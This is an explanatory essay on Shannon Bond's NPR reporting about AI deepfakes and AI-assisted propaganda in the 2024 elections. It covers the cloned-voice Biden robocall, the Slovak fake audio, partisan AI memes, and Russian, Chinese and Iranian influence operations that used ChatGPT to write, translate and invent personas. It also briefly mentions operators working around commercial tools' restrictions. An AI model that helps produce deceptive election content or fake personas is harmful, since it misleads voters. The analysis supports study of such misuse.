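# Shannon Bond's reporting on AI deepfakes in the 2024 elections: what was feared and what happened

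## What Bond reported before the vote: the fear of a deepfake flood

Shannon Bond is an American journalist who reported for NPR, the US public radio network, on the business of large technology companies and the rumours and propaganda that spread through their services. From March 2023 to the end of 2024 she covered whether AI-made fakes would deceive voters, first in the US presidential campaign and then also in that year's elections abroad. In *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, a December 2024 article carried by the NPR station Michigan Public, she concluded that the wave of deepfakes many people feared had not arrived. Her earlier pieces describe what they feared and why.

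Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a short instruction. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Bond (2022), in *As tech evolves, deepfakes will become even harder to spot*, defined the term more loosely, as images or recordings manipulated to misrepresent a person's actions or words. That definition would also cover a clip that an editor has slowed down or cut to change its meaning. Such a clip is a cheapfake, which is misleading media made without AI by cutting, slowing, staging or relabelling real footage. The distinction matters because any campaign could make a cheapfake long before 2023.

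### The predicted chain

The prediction involved several steps. Software would make convincing fakes cheap. People who could never have paid for one would start making them. Somebody would release one so close to the vote that reporters and campaigns had no time to expose it. Voters who saw or heard it would then believe something false, about a candidate or about voting itself, and change their vote or stay home. Every step had to happen for a fake to change an election result, and most of Bond's early evidence was about the first two.

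In March 2023, in the broadcast *AI deepfakes could advance misinformation in the run up to the 2024 election*, Bond described an experiment by Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Mollick used one app to clone his voice and another to animate a photograph. The resulting fake video of himself took eight minutes to make and cost $11. In a companion article, *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*, Bond noted the stiff delivery and odd mouth movements, but thought that people who did not know Mollick well would probably accept the video as real.

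Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Bond that anyone who wants to sway an election can now make more material at very little cost, and that making an expensive thing cheap has large effects. Bond concluded that an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, would no longer need the budget of a state-sponsored troll farm. She told listeners to prepare for lots of deepfakes of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and the Florida governor Ron DeSantis. She thought the risk might be even greater for people running for school board or city council, who have fewer means of answering a fake.

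An $11 price is good evidence that fakes are easy to make, but poor evidence that they will reach voters in a form they find credible. Bond reported two examples of fakes that spread. The right-wing influencer Jack Posobiec and his team made a video in which Biden appeared to announce a draft to send American soldiers to Ukraine. Posobiec told his audience that it was AI and called it a preview of something that could happen, but many people shared it without the disclaimer. Much the same happened to images of Trump surrounded by police, which a researcher had generated while waiting for news of an indictment and had posted as his own creations. Labeling the original was therefore weak protection, since a fake could still mislead people who saw it without the label. Bond had no figure for how many viewers thought the video or the images were real.

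Bond's host, Miles Parks, who covers voting for NPR, was sceptical from his first question. He said that experts had named deepfakes as the thing to worry about in every recent election cycle, but that deepfakes had never become a big deal. Bond's answer was about supply. She said that the tools had improved and that ordinary people now had them. Parks was right about the history. Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson (2025), in *Adaptation and Innovation*, date such warnings to at least the mid to late 2010s.

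Bond had reported similar doubts. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told her on the 2022 programme that people should worry about disinformation in general, not only deepfakes. The programme opened with a poorly made fake of the Ukrainian president telling his soldiers to surrender, which drew attention after hackers briefly put it on Ukrainian television. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an advertisement showing imaginary crises in a second Biden term, with a small notice that it had used AI imagery. Bond's article that week, *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up*, included a reminder that propaganda and false claims about elections are older than AI. In it, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, advised adapting existing defences.

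Her fullest early account, *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble to catch up*, followed in February 2024. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, told her that he saw AI less as a separate threat than as a "threat amplifier". He worried about bogus claims and efforts to discourage voters in the last days before the election, when there is little time to check anything. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, who had worked on elections at Facebook's parent company, worried less about fakes of famous people than about software that could hold a spoken conversation in real time, which he expected probably before November. He imagined it phoning voters in several languages with false information about their own polling places. Like Bond a year earlier, he feared for local contests such as a mayor's race, where there may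 be no reporter left to check a recording.

Lawmakers in 27 states introduced bills on election deepfakes in the first six weeks of 2024, according to Public Citizen, a progressive advocacy group. Many of the bills would require disclaimers, while others would ban deepfakes for 60 or 90 days before a vote, a direct response to the fear of a late fake. Weiner cautioned that under the First Amendment a government generally cannot prohibit lying for its own sake, so a rule has to fit a particular harm. Federal law already prohibited deceiving voters about when and where to vote, with or without AI. Meta's oversight board had just called the company's policy on manipulated media "incoherent", partly because it left out faked audio, the form taken by the campaign's first well-known fake.

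### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, printed the text in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). The voice complained that Republicans wanted Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary, and dismissed this with a Biden catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey." It asked listeners to save their vote for the general election: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November, but prosecutors later alleged that the message suggested it did, according to Ramer (2025) in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

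Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the robocall, and emails the FCC obtained closely fit the first half of the predicted chain. Kramer sent his script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions of the audio, made with ElevenLabs's voice-cloning software. The price was $150. The rest was ordinary telemarketing. Kramer supplied a list of voters, hired a firm to dial them, and had it display the phone number of a former state party chair who was helping to run the Biden write-in campaign. He explained that people are more likely to answer a local number. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the firm had placed 9,581 calls.

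The fake came early enough to be debunked before the polls opened on Tuesday. Confused recipients began phoning the former chair within minutes, and the chair reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning. News outlets covered the story that day, and the White House confirmed that the voice was not Biden's.

Kramer kept quiet until the magician went public a month later. He then said he had wanted to raise the alarm about AI, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to show its flaws. That account fits his statement to investigators that he picked the former chair's number because he knew its owner "would blow it up". Other evidence fits badly. He texted the magician a news report about the calls with the word "shhhhhhh", and the magician said Kramer had asked for their emails to disappear. Kramer had also done paid work for Dean Phillips,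 a congressman running against Biden, though he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing of the call. The FCC concluded that he meant to defraud voters and cause harm.

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-cloned voices. But it fined Kramer $6 million in September for falsifying the caller ID, under an older law that would have applied even if he had hired a human impressionist. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls and fined him $2,000 for each. Lingo Telecom, which had put calls onto the network, faced a proposed fine of $2 million, according to OPB's *A political consultant faces charges and fines for Biden deepfake robocalls* (2024). It settled for $1 million.

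New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. He admitted creating the calls, but a Belknap County jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He then lost a civil suit because he never appeared in court. In November 2025 a federal court awarded $22,500 to three voters and barred him from making similar calls in any US election, according to the League of Women Voters, which had brought the suit with them. Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

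Nobody has measured how many people the call kept at home. Kramer denied that it suppressed turnout, according to Fortune (2024), and pointed to Biden's wide margin, but the margin doesn't show whether anyone stayed home. The published figures set a rough ceiling on the number. New Hampshire Public Radio, using the Secretary of State's figures, reported more than 79,000 write-in votes for Biden; the final figure was 79,100. Phillips came second with 24,377 votes, 54,723 fewer than Biden, out of 123,996 cast in the Democratic primary.

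If each of the 9,581 calls had reached a different person who meant to vote, and all of them had stayed home, the calls would have cut turnout by 7.2 per cent, from 133,577. Even if all the missing voters had been Phillips supporters, Biden would still have led by 45,142 votes with them included. To change the result, each call would have had to keep nearly six Phillips supporters at home.

The real effect was almost certainly far smaller. Couples may share a phone, which raises the upper limit, but Kramer said he had targeted 5,000 people, which lowers it. Some calls will have gone to voicemail, and the news came out a day before the vote. If one call in fifty had cost a vote, the loss would have been 192 votes, or about 0.15 per cent of turnout. The three voters who sued all realised that the voice was not Biden's and voted anyway, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of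 New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), though people who go to court over a fake are hardly a fair sample of those who heard it. The result also mattered little because the January primary awarded no delegates. The same loss could change the outcome of a mayor's race with a margin of 150 votes, the kind of contest that worried Lawson and Bond.

### The Slovak audio

The stronger case of a fake that may have changed an election result came from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. His party lost to that of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. Bond reported these events in her own voice but attributed the causal claim to Weiner, who told her "there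 is a plausible case that that really did impact the outcome". He was more careful than some of the press; The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) had stated flatly that the fake swung the election.

Bond's summary combined two fakes into one. She described a single recording about rigged votes and the price of beer, but Savoia, of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, lists a beer clip posted by the far-right party Republika and a separate, more worrying one about buying votes. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reports in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard the conversation with Tódová, while Savoia, counting both clips, put the audience in the millions.

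The clip's timing matched the prediction, as it spread during Slovakia's pre-election "silence period", when the media may not discuss election developments. But both victims denied it immediately, and fact-checkers backed them up. The International Press Institute (IPI) described the clip as poor, inauthentic-sounding audio over a still image, with the words in subtitles.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, called the idea that this was the first election swung by a deepfake reductive. Much of the suspicion came from Šimečka's apparent lead in the exit polls, but they argue that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated Fico's support. A more basic problem is that exit polls question people who have already voted. If the recording had turned voters against Šimečka, the exit polls would already have reflected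 any votes he lost because of it, so a gap between those polls and the count points to an error in the polls and cannot measure the recording's effect.

Fico also had plenty of other advantages. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and almost four in five regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. More than half believed false stories about election manipulation. A recording can do less to persuade people who already think elections are rigged, but they are also readier to believe it. De Nadal and Jančárik do not call the clip harmless. Prominent politicians shared it, and it appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Researchers find it hard to estimate how far a falsehood spreads through private messaging.

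*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, by contrast, argues that the fake audio played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters for Fico, but notes that its analysis is speculative because data is lacking. Neither paper has figures on how people who heard the recording later voted, so Weiner's "plausible" is about as strong a claim as anyone can make.

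## How AI was used in 2024: partisan memes and foreign propaganda

Six weeks before the US election, Bond wrote in Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024) that the deceptive fakes officials and researchers had worried about might still appear. So far, though, foreign adversaries had mostly used AI to produce more propaganda faster, and partisans had mostly used it to make memes and jokes. Neither use fits the predicted chain very well. A meme can be effective without anyone believing it. Foreign propaganda usually has to be believed to work, but most of the propaganda made with AI hardly reached anyone.

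### Memes for people who had already chosen

An AI meme is an AI-made image or clip that people share as a joke, parody or praise, usually without trying to hide that it is artificial. Trump shared many of them. In August 2024 he posted a picture of Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and falsely claimed that she had endorsed him. Alongside it, he posted pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, some apparently AI-made too. Swift had not endorsed anyone in the race at that point, and she had backed Biden in 2020. Days later Trump said that other people had made the images and he knew nothing more about them.

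Most of the AI images Donald Trump posted came from supporters who typed a description into an image generator, as Bond explained in NPR's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024). They showed him riding a lion, with a bodybuilder's physique, or playing guitar with a Star Wars stormtrooper. Other images attacked his opponents, including one of Vice President Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic candidate, addressing a Soviet-style rally under a hammer and sickle.

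Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Bond that AI is particularly good at turning a written claim into a visual metaphor. The Harris picture is a clear example, since it conveys the accusation that she is a communist whether or not viewers believe the rally took place. Nyhan thought such images were for "reminding people which side they're on". Zeve Sanderson, who studies digital information at New York University, similarly said in the December article carried by Michigan Public that people use these images to make their own candidate look noble and the other one evil, which they could also do with ordinary photo editing, but with more effort.

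Bond found similar uses of AI abroad. In Indonesia, the deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted a deepfake video of Suharto, the country's longtime dictator, endorsing the party's candidates. Suharto died in 2008, so few Indonesians can have taken the endorsement as real. If the video persuaded anyone, it did so by appealing to what Suharto stood for. His son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards, but that doesn't show that the video helped.

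In India, friends of a Jaipur trader named Dilip sent him AI memes on WhatsApp. He liked the ones mocking the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, including one that showed Gandhi as a stupid thief imagining how much he would steal in office. Dilip told NPR that he had made up his mind about his vote anyway. He is only one voter, but he fits Nyhan's description of the people who view such content.

An Indian artist who works with generative AI under the name Sahid SK gave Bond a commercial reason for the jokes. He said an angry candidate is less likely to sue over a meme, which he called a wink, than over an outright misrepresentation. He believed that fear of legal notices was the only reason India had not seen many deepfakes. That is probably too strong, since cheapfakes spread widely in the same election and a candidate could presumably sue over those as well. The fear is most likely to deter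 someone like Sahid SK, who sells his work under a professional name, and would do little to stop an anonymous account or a foreign government.

A parody also works only if viewers know it is one, and its label can get lost when people share it, as Jack Posobiec's disclaimer did. Later viewers then have to judge it by its content and who posted it. In July 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a fake advertisement in which a clone of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Its maker had posted it as a parody, but Musk did not say so. Some of the "Swifties for Trump" pictures had also begun as labelled satire.

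An unlabeled fake is more misleading when its claim is plausible. Few viewers would expect a candidate to call herself a diversity hire in her own advertisement. But celebrities often endorse candidates, so the Swift post was arguably more deceptive, even though Bond called the picture clearly fake. A viewer could recognize that the picture was computer-generated and still think that Swift supported Trump.

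The tools could also make images that weren't jokes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, barred users from making pictures of public figures, but when NPR tried X's new image generator in mid-August, it produced scenes of people apparently stuffing ballot boxes. Such a picture has no famous face to check and could pass as evidence of fraud.

Nyhan doubted that the memes would change votes because, he said, the people who see the most misleading or inflammatory material tend to come from the political fringes and are already polarised. For the same reason, he worried that violent images, even obviously fake ones, might inflame or mobilise people whose views are already extreme. This was an expert's judgement, and Bond had no figures on who saw the pictures or what they did next. It is also less reassuring about turnout, since a meme could add a vote by getting a committed supporter to the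 polls.

### A propaganda operation, stage by stage

In 2024, AI helped influence operations a good deal with writing material in the audience's language and inventing people to say it, but very little with getting it to many voters. Operations publish this material through fake accounts or websites, and it reaches many voters only if somebody with a real following passes it on.

Doppelganger, a Russian operation that researchers at EU DisinfoLab first identified in 2022, shows how the early stages worked. *Russian propaganda in 2024 includes deepfakes, sham websites and social media swarms* (Bond, 2024) describes how it copied the websites of newspapers such as *The Guardian* and *Der Spiegel* and posed as NATO and the German police. The operation also bought Facebook advertisements aimed at French and German readers. The US Treasury sanctioned two Russian companies for running it on behalf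 of Russia's presidential administration.

Doppelganger's operators used OpenAI's models to write comments in five languages, translate and edit articles, produce headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The company had closed accounts belonging to Doppelganger and four other operations. A Chinese network known as Spamouflage wrote posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, and a Russian group that OpenAI named Bad Grammar used the models to help code a program that posted on Telegram. An Iranian group wrote and translated long articles. All five operations mixed AI material with older kinds, such as human-written text or memes copied from elsewhere.

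In *How Russia is using artificial intelligence in its propaganda operations*, a July 2024 broadcast, Bond said that AI text often avoids the grammar mistakes and badly translated idioms that used to give foreign propaganda away. But some operators carelessly published part of their instructions to the chatbot, and OpenAI found that others had posted its refusals to help them.

Propagandists also used AI to invent the people who appeared to be posting. Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv and the fifth operation in OpenAI's report, used it to write names and biographies for fake accounts that posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. In her July broadcast, Bond covered a Russian bot farm, a large set of automated fake accounts. The US Justice Department said a Russian intelligence officer ran it with Kremlin money. The bot farm used AI software to create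 profiles on X. One of them, supposedly a man in Minneapolis, posted videos of Vladimir Putin justifying Russia's actions in Ukraine. X took down almost 1,000 accounts.

Clement Briens, an analyst at the cybersecurity firm Recorded Future, told Bond that this way of working cost less than a hundredth as much as paying professional trolls in countries such as Macedonia or the Philippines. That comparison covers only the trolls' labour. An operation also has other expenses, such as advertising and influencers, so its total costs would fall by a smaller proportion. If trolls' wages made up half of a budget, for example, cutting them to a hundredth would reduce the whole budget by 49.5 per cent.

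Sham news sites give the posts something to link to. Recorded Future and other researchers were following a Russia-linked network of such sites, which seemed to use AI to rewrite articles from real news sites. A false story looks more credible on a site full of ordinary news. Bond called this a form of "information laundering" that AI had made much easier. This is the one early stage where AI directly affects whether readers believe what they see, though someone still has to bring them to the site.

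The five operations mostly failed to reach real users. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation has spread, and none scored above 2. A 2 means an operation is active on several platforms but has not spread to communities of real users. Some posts from Spamouflage accounts got replies only from other fake accounts in the network. Real people who did respond sometimes called the posts fake, Bond reported in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*.

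Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI and previously did similar work at Facebook's parent company, told Bond that the operations failed at distribution, which means getting content in front of real people in a form they find credible. AI gives a propagandist more text and better translations, but not followers or a reputation that makes strangers trust the text, so a troll farm that nobody reads gains little from writing more. Nimmo did not expect the failures to last forever, and warned that operations that fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

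OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products do little harm, and it can only count the operations it catches. The bot farm's reach is also uncertain. Government screenshots showed very few followers, but X did not answer further questions. US intelligence agencies, which had no product to defend, took a similar view to OpenAI's in September, when an official told reporters that they considered AI a "malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), from the office that oversees those agencies, ranked Russia first in the amount of AI material about the election. Russia had made text, images, audio and video, though it had not released or spread all of it to the same degree.

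The agencies said foreign governments would have to overcome three obstacles before AI content became a greater risk: getting around the restrictions in commercial tools without being noticed, developing sophisticated models of their own, and targeting and distributing the content well. A government with a good enough model of its own would largely avoid the first obstacle, but it would still have to get the content to the right audience, which is also Nimmo's point.

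Cheap production may still matter because it allows many attempts. Andy Carvin of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told Bond that Russia's campaigns are like cheaply manufactured goods, turned out in the hope that one becomes the toy of the season. If, for example, each fake has a one in 500 chance of catching on, ten fakes give a 2 per cent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give about 86 per cent. But this assumes that each fake's chance is independent of the others. If all 1,000 go out through the same accounts that nobody follows, they will probably all fail.

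### The clumsy videos that people shared

The Russian fakes that spread widely at the end of the campaign relied more on staging than on AI. In the last two weeks, officials and researchers flagged at least three videos. One made baseless accusations against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate. Another seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. In the third, a man claiming to be a Haitian immigrant said he had voted in one Georgia county and was on his way to vote in another. Federal officials attributed all three to Russia. On NPR the day before the election, Bond called them "pretty clumsy videos" with obvious signs of fakery, which many people had shared anyway.

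The Pennsylvania and Georgia videos were cheapfakes made with staged footage. The Pennsylvania video showed hands opening envelopes, but the envelopes and ballots didn't match the ones the county used. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told PolitiFact that the men in the Georgia video were probably West African immigrants recruited in St Petersburg, since the operation had hired such actors before.

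Linvill traced the videos to Storm-1516, an operation his team had first identified in 2023. He regards it as the successor to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm that posed as Americans online in 2016. The older group relied on fake accounts. In *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (Michigan Public, 2024), Bond explained that Storm-1516 instead passes its videos to influencers and sham news sites, and real Americans then share them. The first X account that Linvill found sharing the Georgia video later deleted it. Its owner told NPR that the video had come from Telegram and might not be accurate. How the video got from its makers to that account remained unclear.

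NPR's *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024) cites a CNN report that a registered Russian agent had paid an influencer in New Jersey to post videos with false claims of election fraud. The US Justice Department also accused the Russian state broadcaster RT of passing nearly $10 million to pro-Trump influencers, who said they did not know where the money came from.

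Many people also joined in without being paid. Linvill told Bond that the Russians had worked to connect with real people, and that years of Trump's attacks on the honesty of elections had left many Americans ready to believe stories of fraud. Copies of the Bucks County video turned up in an "Election Integrity Community" on X, where Musk's political action committee had invited more than 40,000 members to post suspected cases of fraud.

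Bucks County issued a denial three hours after the video appeared, but the denial did not spread as widely. Users on X shared it fewer than 100 times, while the video had hundreds of thousands of views soon after its release, according to Michigan Public's *Voting officials face an 'uphill battle' to fight election lies* (2024). Comparing shares with views exaggerates the gap, because far more people see a post than share it. The view count also doesn't show how many people believed the video, and some will have seen it in posts that mocked it.

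Other fake videos from the same weeks carried the FBI's insignia. Researchers thought these were probably Russian too, but hardly anyone noticed them. Linvill described them as "high volume and low impact", seen mostly by Russia's own marketing bots. Storm-1516, by contrast, had poor props but a good network. The comparison fits Nimmo's account better than it fits the early fear that realistic fakes would be the problem, although it isn't a clean test because the videos differed in content as well as in how they spread.

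### Later operations in real publications

Bond returned to the subject in June 2025, when OpenAI said it had disrupted ten more operations in three months, including job scams as well as propaganda. One Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", wrote both posts and the replies to them to imitate a real discussion. It posted comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then produced an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. Its staff also had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work. Nimmo's view had hardly changed. "For these operations, better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," he said in Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*.

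In October 2026 OpenAI reported two operations that had been much more successful than earlier ones. It rated a Russian operation 5 on the six-point scale and an Iranian one 4, while few earlier cases had rated above 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Huo Jingnan, not Bond, covered the story for NPR in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI found that planting stories in established news outlets had apparently reached more people than posting through fake accounts.

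The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It ran a sham think tank whose local researchers produced most of its material and seem not to have known who employed them. By its own account, the group also impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for Bandera's admirers.

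AI played a modest part in this. The operators used it for some fakes, including forged leaks and scripts for fake recordings, but they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. In those reports they took credit for events they had not caused, so their claims of success are poor evidence. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

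The Iranian operation is harder to reconcile with Nimmo's argument. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished almost 100 of them. Linvill thought AI had been more than a shortcut here, because the writing was convincing enough for real publications to accept, which would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation a few years earlier. Better prose can help an article reach readers when editors choose partly for writing quality, even if it does nothing for a fake account without followers.

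The operation's success is less certain. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. One of the fake journalists posted on the American site Daily Kos, but did not have to fool an editor, because anyone can join the site's community section and staff do not review posts there before publication. Better evidence of success comes from the Middle East Monitor, a British-based site that published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since taken down their author pages.

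## Did deepfakes matter less than predicted? Bond's verdict and the evidence

In the December article carried by Michigan Public, Bond wrote of 2024, in her own words, that "the feared wave of deceptive, targeted deepfakes didn't really materialize". She was judging only whether many fakes meant to fool particular voters appeared. She did not say in that sentence how the fakes that did appear affected anyone's vote.

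Zeve Sanderson told Bond "It wasn't quite the year of AI elections like many folks foretold", but cautioned that people may have used AI in ways that are harder to detect. He thought researchers still had no rigorous sense of "how generative AI was used at scale, by whom, for what purposes". Hany Farid did not think AI had changed the outcome of the US election, but he thought it had affected people's thinking and would continue to. Both of Farid's answers are judgements, since he also thought it hard to connect the known fakes to how people voted. The first is easier to accept, because changing a presidential result takes a lot of votes in the right states and is much harder than affecting some people's thinking.

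Bond's verdict and the article's headline, *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a deepfake need not deceive anyone. The headline covers videos like Golkar's of the dead Suharto, which Bond's verdict leaves out. It also echoes Farid, who described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" and had expected "death by a thousand cuts" more than a bombshell fake on the eve of the vote. Still, a person who read only the headline would probably think the feared flood of deepfakes had arrived.

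### Counting the fakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's tracker of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they sorted the cases by intent. They counted a fake that put words in a candidate's mouth as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question, or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech. By this test, 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters.

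Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, then corrected this to half. Four of the cases were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Without those, 39 of 74 cases, or 53 per cent, were not deceptive, which is a slim majority. It is hard to call the other 35 a wave of deceptive political deepfakes in a year of elections around the world.

But AI can still do harm when nobody intends to deceive. A chatbot that gives a voter wrong information about an election falls in the non-deceptive half, yet the voter may be just as misled. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and say that chatbots often get questions about elections wrong.

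They also estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Steve Kramer paid $150 for the fake Biden recording, so AI may have saved him little or nothing compared with hiring an impressionist. The estimate is good evidence that the fakes of 2024 did not depend on AI, but weaker evidence that the same people would have made them without it. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a national campaign or a government, but it might well deter a bored supporter or somebody with a grudge against a school board candidate.

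Cheapfakes were also much more common. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI content among the false claims it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. However, cheapfakes may be easier to prove, because fact-checkers can often produce the original footage. An AI fake has no original, so some doubtful cases may never have been counted.

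The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, described the same year very differently. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) records 215 incidents, with at least one in 80 per cent of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents, and foreign actors produced a fifth. The source of 46 per cent was unknown.

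The panel tried to record every reported political use of AI, including ordinary campaign material, so its total is a poor measure of how many deceptive deepfakes there were. One incident was enough to put a country among the 80 per cent, and the average was only a little over four per country. AI use was widespread across elections, but the year can still be called quiet on the question Bond asked, which was whether voters faced a wave of targeted fakes.

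The panel classed 69 per cent of the incidents as playing a harmful role in the election. But IPIE (2025) explained in a press release that the database came from media coverage, and that the figure reflects how the incidents were portrayed. Reporters are more likely to write about a malicious fake than about a party that used AI to tidy up its leaflets. The panel also acknowledged that the impact on any particular election remains difficult to measure.

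All of these counts depend on somebody noticing a fake and reporting it. A voice message that circulates in a family's WhatsApp group may never reach a journalist, and a fake that fools everyone who hears it will not be counted. AI-written text is probably the largest gap, because it is usually harder to recognise than a cloned voice. Trackers can also count content made without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan found that *WIRED*'s tracker had listed a video with a hired actor as AI.

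In a footnote, they considered whether they had only 78 cases because deepfakes were rare or because the tracker had missed many. They pointed out that other lists were of similar size, including one with 133 entries by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank. That similarity is less reassuring if the lists' compilers relied on much the same news coverage, because they would all have missed the same cases.

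The counts also give each case the same weight, whether a clip reached a few hundred people or millions, so even a perfect list could not show how much the fakes mattered.

### Whether anyone could have seen an effect

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no conclusive evidence that AI content had directly altered the outcome of any major election in 2024, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024). They still warned of damage to public trust.

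That finding is less reassuring if an effect would have been hard to detect. If a fake persuaded one voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would move by one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close race. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and would almost certainly miss it. In an evenly divided electorate, a randomised experiment would need about 157,000 people who had seen the fake and as many who had not to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. The election result doesn't help either, because nobody knows what it would have been without the fake. So a deepfake could have changed a close result in 2024 without leaving conclusive evidence.

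Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people overestimated AI's influence on elections because they overestimate persuasion in general. Much of their evidence comes from experiments on ordinary campaigning. A review of 40 field experiments in the United States found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. Another experiment showed advertisements on social media to 2 million persuadable voters for eight months and found small but detectable effects on turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, neither turnout nor opinions of the candidates changed measurably.

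None of those experiments tested deepfakes, and it is unclear how far their results apply to them. Unlike an advertisement, which openly argues for a side, a deepfake can pass for evidence. If people believed a fake recording of a candidate planning to rig a vote, it would be more like a scandal than an advertisement. A rare fake could also matter even if the average effect is zero. On the other hand, Simon and Altay cite research in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but barely changed how people felt about a candidate or meant to vote. Planting a false belief may therefore also change few votes, though gaining a belief may not work the same way as losing one.

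In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message and don't need a realistic fake to be convinced. More misinformation mostly competes for the attention of the same partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan think this applies best to close, polarised races between parties that are equally able to reach voters. It probably applies less well to a primary, where the candidates share a party, or to a local contest in which most voters have no firm opinion of any candidate. Those are the races that worried Bond in 2023, and the global lists are least likely to cover them.

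Both pairs of researchers had doubted the predictions before 2024, and they deserve credit for that, since the flood of deepfakes did not come. Their earlier doubt is also a reason to check their reasoning carefully, because the outcome matched what they already believed.

### The 2026 midterms

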